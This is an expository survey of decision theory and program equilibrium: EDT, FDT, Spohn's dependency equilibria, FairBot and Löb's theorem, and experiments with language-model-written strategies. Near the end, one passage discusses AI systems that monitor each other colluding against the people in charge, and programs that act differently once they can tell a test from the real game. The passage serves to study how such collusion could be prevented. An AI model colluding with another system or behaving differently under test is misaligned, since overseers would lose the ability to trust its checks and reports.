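Some philosophers have argued that EDT, properly applied, also recommends defecting. Their argument began with a medical puzzle. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1% risk. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains if smoking would raise its estimated probability of having the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, because each percentage point lowers its expected payoff by $9,800. Critics of EDT find this absurd, since refraining can't remove a lesion.

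The *tickle defence*, associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells, is that the agent already has the relevant evidence. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and the agent can feel that desire (the "tickle"). Once it has accounted for the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke.

The defence works the same way when players resemble each other only in their inclinations. Suppose that in half of all pairs both players feel drawn to cooperate, in the other half both feel drawn to defect, and each player independently follows the inclination 90% of the time. An agent that ignores its inclination calculates that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.82 if it cooperates and 0.18 if it defects. The gap is 0.64, so it cooperates. But if the agent notices that it feels drawn to cooperate, it knows that the other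 player does too and will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so the gap is 0 and the agent defects.

Against an exact copy, this doesn't work. The players in the example depart from their inclinations independently, whereas a copy shares every step from the inclination to the choice, including any decision to resist it. Knowing how it feels doesn't tell the agent how its reasoning will end, and the end of that reasoning is what it has in common with the copy. Its choice would stop being evidence only if it already knew what it was going to choose. Lewis himself objected to imagining an agent that is certain of its act and still deliberating about it. (Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself is a question in its own right.)

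Jeffrey, whose formula EDT agents use, later proposed a further condition called *ratifiability*. The agent supposes that it has decided on an option, works out what this decision is evidence of, and checks whether it would now prefer a different option. Cooperating with a copy seems to fail this test, because an agent that has decided to cooperate expects its copy to cooperate too, and could then get 3 by defecting. Defecting seems to pass, because an agent that has decided to defect expects its copy to defect and would only lose by switching.

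This treats the decision and the act as separate events, and assumes that the copy shares only the decision. If the copy would also share any last-minute change of mind, an agent that decided to cooperate and then defected should expect to get 1, not 3, so cooperation would pass.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, suggests that defenders of CDT should accept a ratifiability condition as well, but notes that sometimes no act meets it. In a game of chicken against a copy, for example, a driver who has decided to swerve expects the copy to swerve and would rather go straight, while a driver who has decided to go straight expects a crash and would rather swerve. Schwarz had assumed that such agents should stay undecided, in a state where no option looks better than continued indecision, but he then found problems in which no such state is stable.

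### Equilibria with correlated choices

EDT's condition concerns one agent's beliefs, but an equilibrium requires both players' beliefs to be consistent with each other. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) defines an equilibrium for players who expect their choices to be correlated. It is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes in which every action with positive probability gives its player the highest expected payoff *conditional on taking it*. A Nash equilibrium instead requires the players' choices to be independent.

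One dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs, assigns these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Agent defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player does too with probability ¾, and the agent expects a payoff of ¾ × 2 = 1.5. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability ¼, and the agent expects ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. The expected payoffs are equal, so the agent may take either action. The same holds for the other player.

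The example belongs to a family. Let *x* be the probability that each player cooperates. The probabilities are then

both cooperate: *x*(1 + *x*)/2
each player alone cooperates: *x*(1 − *x*)/2
both defect: (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2

and each player expects 1 + *x* from either action. For every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, the gap between *s* and *t* is exactly ½, EDT's threshold, because players who sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect must be indifferent between the two. At *x* = 0 both players are certain to defect and get 1 each. At *x* = 1 both are certain to cooperate and get 2 each.

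If the agent is sure to cooperate, defecting has probability 0, so probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn solves this by approaching the equilibrium through distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. As *x* approaches 1 in the family above, the payoffs of cooperating and defecting both approach 2, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mathematicians still disagree about such cases. Under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition under which some are not.

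Spohn's definition also allows unequal equilibria. In one, three outcomes each have probability ⅓: both players cooperate, both defect, or only the agent cooperates. The agent expects a payoff of 1 whatever it does, and the other player expects 2.

More generally, Spohn proved that any combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends the result to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Cooperating can therefore be consistent with maximizing one's conditional expected payoff, but so can mutual defection. Which equilibrium applies depends on what the players believe about each other, and the definition doesn't cover how those beliefs arise.

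Spohn himself doubted whether such beliefs make sense. He had the idea about 24 years before the 2007 paper and put it aside. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he still accepted that defection was the only rational choice in a single round. He argued that an agent whose probability for the other's cooperation varied with its own act must be imagining that it had a causal influence. He later came to think that the correlation could instead come from a common cause of both players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions. The players can preserve this "entanglement" and cooperate, or break it and defect. In a later paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus describe the approach as keeping the causal independence of the players' choices while giving up their probabilistic independence. Appealing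 to a common cause answers the charge that Spohn's players believe in a causal loop, but a defender of CDT can accept the correlation and still ask why it should guide the choice.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami start from each player's beliefs instead of a joint distribution. A player's *social projection function* maps each strategy they might adopt to the strategies they would then expect from the others. In an *evidential equilibrium*, each player chooses a strategy that is best for them given the expectations their own function assigns to it. The equilibrium is *consistent* if those expectations are also correct. When the functions are constant, so that players learn nothing about the others from their own choices, the consistent equilibria are the Nash equilibria.

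Suppose instead that each player expects the other to cooperate with the same probability *p* that they choose themselves. With the standard payoffs, each expects 1 + *p*, as two copies tossing separate coins would, so each sets *p* to 1. Both cooperate, and the equilibrium is consistent because both are right about the other. But if only one player reasons like this, and the other expects cooperation regardless of their own choice, the first cooperates and the second defects. This is also an evidential equilibrium, although the cooperator's belief is false and the cooperator receives nothing. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami accept this because they want to describe how people behave. In their view, people who treat their own choice as evidence are using a heuristic that can mislead.

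### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with EDT's defenders about cooperating with a copy and with CDT's defenders about smoking. They designed FDT to give both verdicts with a single rule. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

The three theories differ in what an agent imagines changing when it considers an option *a*. In simplified notation, each agent picks the *a* that maximizes

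EDT: E(U | act = *a*)
CDT: E(U | do(act = *a*))
FDT: E(U | do(output = *a*))

where E is the expected value and U is how good the result is. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting a variable to a value, updating everything that depends on it, and leaving everything else as it was.

When an agent faces its exact copy, both acts depend on the output of their shared procedure, but neither act depends on the other. A CDT agent imagines changing only its own act, so it defects. An FDT agent imagines changing the output, which would change both acts, so it compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares call this dependence on a shared computation *subjunctive dependence*.

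The lesion, on the other hand, doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision. An FDT agent therefore assigns cancer the same probability whether it imagines smoking or refraining, so it smokes, whereas an EDT agent without the tickle defence refrains.

One argument for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem concerns commitments. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because this would cause the million to be there. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because this would cause nothing good. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent about to be copied would also agree to a commitment that made both copies cooperate. A defender of CDT can accept all this and answer that an agent that made no such commitment isn't bound by one.

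The smoking lesion problem is also weaker evidence against EDT than it first appears. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the tickle defence leads an EDT agent to smoke, but say that it also leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That isn't obviously so when the prediction comes from an exact simulation, because the defence fails against an exact copy. An EDT agent might therefore smoke and still cooperate with its copy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT also goes wrong in other problems, where the defence doesn't help.

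FDT and EDT also recommend different choices in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose that two Scots playing the prisoner's dilemma make the same choice 80% of the time because of a national habit, and that neither knows anything about the other's reasoning. An EDT agent that can't explain the pattern away cooperates, because it expects a payoff of 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. An FDT agent defects, because it treats the pattern as a mere correlation.

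MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve running or modelling their reasoning, so an FDT agent would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was meant to motivate the theory. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on related theories, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this conclusion. The objection doesn't affect exact copies, which share a procedure by definition, but it does limit how often FDT would lead people to cooperate with each other.

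### What would follow from a different output

An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if its procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. If the procedure returns "defect" for this problem, then its returning "cooperate" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 adding up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on the output, and they don't yet know how to construct one in general.

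Schwarz explains why this is serious in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee's report on their paper. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If it is mathematically impossible for FDT to recommend two boxes, then supposing that it does implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. An agent that supposes the falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic will have inconsistent probabilities. It also isn't clear what else should change, including whether the procedure would give different answers to other problems. MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic might have no atoms.

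Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible, and people often reason sensibly about how others' predictions of them would differ if they were going to act differently. These examples show that agents can be uncertain about logical facts and explore the consequences, but they don't provide a rule for deciding which consequences to keep when the supposition is known to be false.

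Schwarz asks why FDT agents can't suppose something false but possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here". Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different procedure. They objected that the agent would also have to imagine its predictors responding as though its *actual* procedure behaved differently, which reintroduces the impossible supposition. The case of two copies may be easier, because one can imagine both running a different program without imagining that any program returns something other than its real output. But the agent must then decide to change both programs together instead of only its own, and a defender of CDT would dispute that choice.

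### When two programs count as the same procedure

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then reverse its sign, or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case the two calculators do exactly the same thing. Nothing inside the machines settles which description is right. He concludes that FDT's recommendations are indeterminate if they depend on such descriptions.

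He raises a related problem using a series of cases that starts with a lesion and ends with a sophisticated predictor, each slightly more like a mind than the one before. Somewhere along the series an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

In a reply to MacAskill, Demski says that "FDT" was partly an umbrella term for several theories and that its vagueness was to some extent deliberate. He thinks indeterminacy is a problem for other theories too. EDT, for example, has this problem when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

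The worry about interpretation matters little for exact copies. Two copies of a program with the same input, on the same kind of machine, count as running the same procedure under any interpretation that treats them alike. The worry does matter for near-copies and for programs that different people wrote independently, because an FDT agent then needs to know whether the programs differ in notation or in reasoning, and how much similarity is enough.

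### Disputed verdicts

Critics also reject FDT's recommendations in cases where they are clear. In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent, predicted that it would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never face another predictor. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death, because if its procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. CDT and EDT agents both take the right box and pay the $100.

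Demski defends taking the left box by evaluating *policies*, or plans for what to do in each possible situation, using the probabilities from before the agent saw the bomb. A policy of taking the left box leads to death once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking the right box always costs $100. MacAskill objects that the agent can already see the bomb. One can accept this objection without giving up cooperation between copies, since an EDT agent avoids the bomb and still cooperates.

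Schwarz objects to cooperation itself. He calls FDT's advice in the twin prisoner's dilemma "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. An FDT agent therefore has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent remains childless and avoids the misery.

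A commenter on Schwarz's page replied that the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible if the predictors are perfect, and rare if they are nearly perfect. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is to give both kinds of agent the same decision problems, however those problems arose, and see which does better. CDT agents generally win by that test, so the result depends on which test is used. Schwarz's argument repeats Lewis's point about unequal opportunities.

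Both critics offer other ways to get cooperation. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares enough about others that cooperating becomes its dominant option. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to characters and rules as well as to acts. Defecting may then be the right act even though it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates, for instance because others can recognize such people and treat them better.

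*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate over FDT as an impasse and suggests reading FDT as a theory of commitment. On that reading, much of what FDT's defenders say about copies is compatible with CDT, since an agent that expects to be copied has a causal reason to commit to cooperating before it is copied. The two theories still differ on what an agent should do if it learns that it has a copy only when it is too late to commit.

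## Agents that read each other's source code

A commitment to cooperate can influence another player only if that player can check it. A program can check another program's commitment by reading its source code before either of them acts.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 values a dollar spent on cleaning those of Town 2 at 3 units. For each dollar they both spend, each fund gains 4 units if both fight global warming and 3 if both clean streets. If only one cleans streets, it gains 5 and the other gains 2. These are the standard payoffs with 2 added to each, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld also suppose that software manages both funds, which publish their code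 because donors demand transparency.

### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. The two actions determine the players' payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the first cooperative equilibrium of this kind to Preston McAfee in 1984 and to Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) later found it again. All of them used essentially the same program, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise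 defects. (It needs access to its own text, or must be a *quine*, a program that can reproduce its own source code.)

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, which makes this a program equilibrium.

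But this cooperation fails if the programs differ by even one character. If one player's version has an extra space, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", even though this means the same thing. Two charitable funds would almost certainly have different code, since each would include material about its own causes. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

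A program that decides whether to cooperate by looking for particular words in its opponent's source code can be exploited. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent contained a particular word. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

A better test would look at what the other program does, by running it with one's own code as its input and copying the result. This works if one player submits such a program first and the other then responds, because the second player does best by submitting a program that cooperates. But if both players submit one, each program waits for the other's result and neither finishes. Researchers have fixed this either by replacing the simulation with a proof or by making the simulation stop at random.

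### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, in which statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

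It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom gave the right answer for a valid reason. In fact the two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

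*If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", then it can prove P.*

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument has four steps:

1. If P is provable, FairBot's search finds a proof and FairBot cooperates, so P is true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from FairBot's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P.
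4. Each FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

The condition in Löb's theorem is hard to meet because a formal system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable. If a system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", then by the theorem it could prove that 0 = 1. The condition holds in FairBot's case because FairBot's code makes P true whenever P has a proof.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Gödel's methods can produce a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, then P, which is what S means. The system can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and so it can prove P.

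Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The first program ensures that if B is provable, A is true, and the second ensures that if A is provable, B is true. If "A and B" is provable, then each part is provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, and so do many that use different axioms.

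Whether a program like this cooperates with a copy of itself depends on what it tries to prove. A program that defects if it can prove that the other program defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against its copy, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same one that shows FairBot cooperates with its copy, with the two actions exchanged. Filan compares both programs to self-fulfilling prophecies, and the programmer should set up the one that leads to cooperation.

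### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They quote Binmore, who thinks that rational behavior should include the ability to exploit bad play. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if the other program passes two tests:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
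2. Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, and in each case the two programs cooperate. No program can get PrudentBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

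The second test needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires showing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would not even cooperate with itself.

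### Limited searches

No procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so a computer could not run FairBot and PrudentBot as defined so far. Critch's version of FairBot checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem doesn't show whether two such programs cooperate, because a proof of cooperation might exist but be too long.

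Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the system can prove that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows fast enough, the system can prove that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold. With an efficient encoding of proofs, *f* only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. If *p*(*k*) is the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself", the theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate when their limit is large enough. With a very small limit, they defect. The result extends to differently written programs with different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and that each searches longer when the other's code is longer.

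Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used symmetry to solve an open problem: what happens when FairBot meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code turns it into the other. In their proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. In both cases, one program cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

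They checked this and their other results in the proof assistant Lean. AI agents wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines over two months.

In *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (December 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander proposed a program that searches for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, because it could prove anything. The proposed program instead goes through all proofs in order. It cooperates if it first finds a proof that the other program's cooperation is provable, and defects if it first finds a proof that the other program's defection is proved earlier in the list than its own defection. If it finds neither, it runs forever.

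Like FairBot, this program cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself and defects against DefectBot, but it lacks an awkward feature of FairBot. transhumanist_atom_understander found the two conditions by brute force and doesn't yet have a rationale for them.

All these programs face the practical difficulty that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Filan treats the proofs as a model of agents that have good grounds for their beliefs about each other, but doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

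### A simulation that stops

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers the second repair, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. The program is "grounded" in the sense that the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that acts without running another.

Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 1%. The first may cooperate at once, or it may simulate the second, which may cooperate at once or simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain averages 1/0.01 = 100 runs. The chance that it exceeds 500 runs is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%, and the chance that it goes on forever is zero. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies the answer of the run it simulated. Both programs therefore cooperate every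 time, even though each has only a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating the other.

DefectBot does badly against the grounded program, which cooperates with probability 0.01 and otherwise copies its defection. With the standard payoffs, DefectBot earns

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02,

compared with the 2 it could have had by cooperating. The grounded program earns 0.99, slightly less than if it had simply defected, so unlike FairBot it can lose a little to a defector.

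Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

This rises with *p* as long as ε is below ½, so always cooperating is the best response. The opponent also can't behave well in the simulation and badly in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. (What this implies for an agent that knows it might be in a simulation is a separate question.)

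Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The program instead copies the move from the next simulation down. Cooperation in the repeated game requires each round to count for at least half as much as the one before, and cooperation between the programs likewise requires each simulation to start another with probability at least ½.

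The table shows what each program earns with the standard payoffs when ε is 1%.

| | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra space | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Grounded program** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |

Players who use different approaches can still cooperate. Oesterheld shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the grounded program all cooperate with one another, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. For example, if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the grounded program. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the grounded program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time and would fail PrudentBot's second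 test. The modified PrudentBot accepts programs that defect against DefectBot with sufficiently high probability.

If the grounded program plays against two others and simulates both 99% of the time, each run starts 1.98 new simulations on average, so they multiply faster than they end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this, but the program may then be unable to tell who deserves punishment, because a simulated player who defects might only be punishing someone else.

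Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which give lower counts. The simulations can't nest deeper than the original count, so they always end. The program can also check several simulated rounds to find which program defected first.

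### Many equilibria

Reading each other's code makes many outcomes possible, not only good ones. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result about which payoffs can occur in equilibrium. A combination of expected payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of independently chosen strategies produces it and each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold them down to by punishing them.

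In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst punishment is defection, which limits the other player's payoff to 1. If one player cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, their expected payoffs are 1 − *p* + 2*q* and 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Both are at least 1 as long as neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other, so any such pair can be an equilibrium.

Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the standard payoffs, the first player expects 2.4 and the second only 1.2. The second player accepts this because the first has submitted a program that always defects unless the second submits the agreed program, and the second would get only 1 by defecting in return. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so the players also face the problem of settling on one equilibrium.

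The theorem relies on programs that compare the text of their source code, as CliqueBot does. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other can achieve almost the same range of payoffs if they share random numbers, but not if each program has its own.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this literature by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs and write their own. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' descriptive names and comments were removed, and 84% of the time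 when random strings also replaced every other name in the code.

In a second experiment, the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The model could then read the opponent's code and write a new program. This cycle repeated ten times in each of ten runs. The model's instructions were to maximize its payoff, to maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to maximize it using deception where that helped. The experiment also used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

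The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first exchange and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen in a population where types that earn more than average become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers always won.

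This is good evidence that language models can read and write strategic code, but weaker evidence that reading code leads them to cooperate. The programs played each other for ten rounds at a time, so they could reward and punish each other without reading each other's code, and they increasingly did so.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Most agents will know something about each other's code without having all of it. They may know only that they come from the same company, or have seen how the other program responds to some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. A program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call its caution.

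They took eight programs, including FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and set the payoffs at 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. With full access to code, they found 21 extreme equilibria, which can be mixed to produce the rest. In the first of three groups, both players always cooperate. The second group contains a single equilibrium, in which mutual cooperation has probability 11/18 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. In the third, both players always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended up fully cooperative.

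They then reduced the information available. With caution at 0.8, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity left only mutual defection. Removing 48% made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 14% for information about the programs' behavior and 7% for information about their code. A program that demanded certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the eight programs chosen, and some also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

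A more general result applies whichever programs are used, as long as each player can always replace theirs with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If the players don't choose their programs at random, the only possible outcomes are the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing a program in advance therefore does little to support cooperation if the program can tell a test from the real game.

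Duclaux and colleagues are interested in preventing cooperation as well as achieving it. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check or argue against another. If each system would gain by reporting the other but both would prefer that neither did, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation means collusion against the people in charge. Limiting what the systems can learn about each other could help prevent this.

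### Who is making the choice

FairBot follows a rule that a programmer chose, without weighing payoffs or working out what would be rational. It would follow the same rule even if mutual cooperation were the worst outcome for everyone. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the rational players in a program game are the programmers.

A programmer who accepts CDT can submit FairBot against another FairBot, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. EDT gives the same advice. This makes the theory less controversial than the arguments about copies, but also less relevant to them. Hofstadter's players had no such influence over each other, because they couldn't read each other's reasoning.

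Critch argues that CDT still faces a difficulty once the programs are running. Suppose two FairBots on separate computers print their answers at the same moment. Critch says it is logically impossible for either to print "defect" and collect 3, because no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. But what one prints can't affect what the other prints, so it might seem that either would do better to defect. A defender of CDT can agree that FairBot couldn't have printed anything else and conclude that it never had a choice to make. The disagreement returns if the program is an agent that works out for itself what to do after the other has read its code.

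The theory also assumes that players are willing to reveal their code. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms, for example, usually are not, because what one gains another tends to lose. The theory doesn't explain how an agent could discover a program like FairBot for itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like to see a system that learns on its own that it can use the grounded program. Giving learning systems access to each other's workings may not be enough. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by reinforcement learning had such access and still did not settle on cooperation.

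## How much similarity cooperation needs

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know that they are partly alike. Under EDT, an agent should cooperate with an exact copy and defect against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. In cases between these two, the agent needs to know how much similarity is enough to justify cooperating.

### A scale from strangers to copies

Kundu and colleagues measure similarity with a single number, *b*. It is the probability an agent assigns to another agent changing its strategy in the same way if it changes its own. Take a symmetric game in which everyone plays the strategy *s*. An agent that considers switching to *s′* expects each of the others, independently, to switch to *s′* as well with probability *b*, and otherwise to keep playing *s*. If no switch would raise any agent's expected payoff on these assumptions, *s* is a *b-similarity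 equilibrium*. With two players, the condition is that for every *s′*,

u(*s*, *s*) ≥ (1 − *b*) u(*s′*, *s*) + *b* u(*s′*, *s′*),

where u is the agent's payoff and its own strategy comes first.

When *b* is 0, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes the usual test for a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone else's strategy stays fixed. When *b* is 1, only the last term remains, so the payoff when everyone uses *s* must be at least as high as when everyone uses any other strategy. This makes *s* the best common strategy, which Hofstadter's argument also selects.

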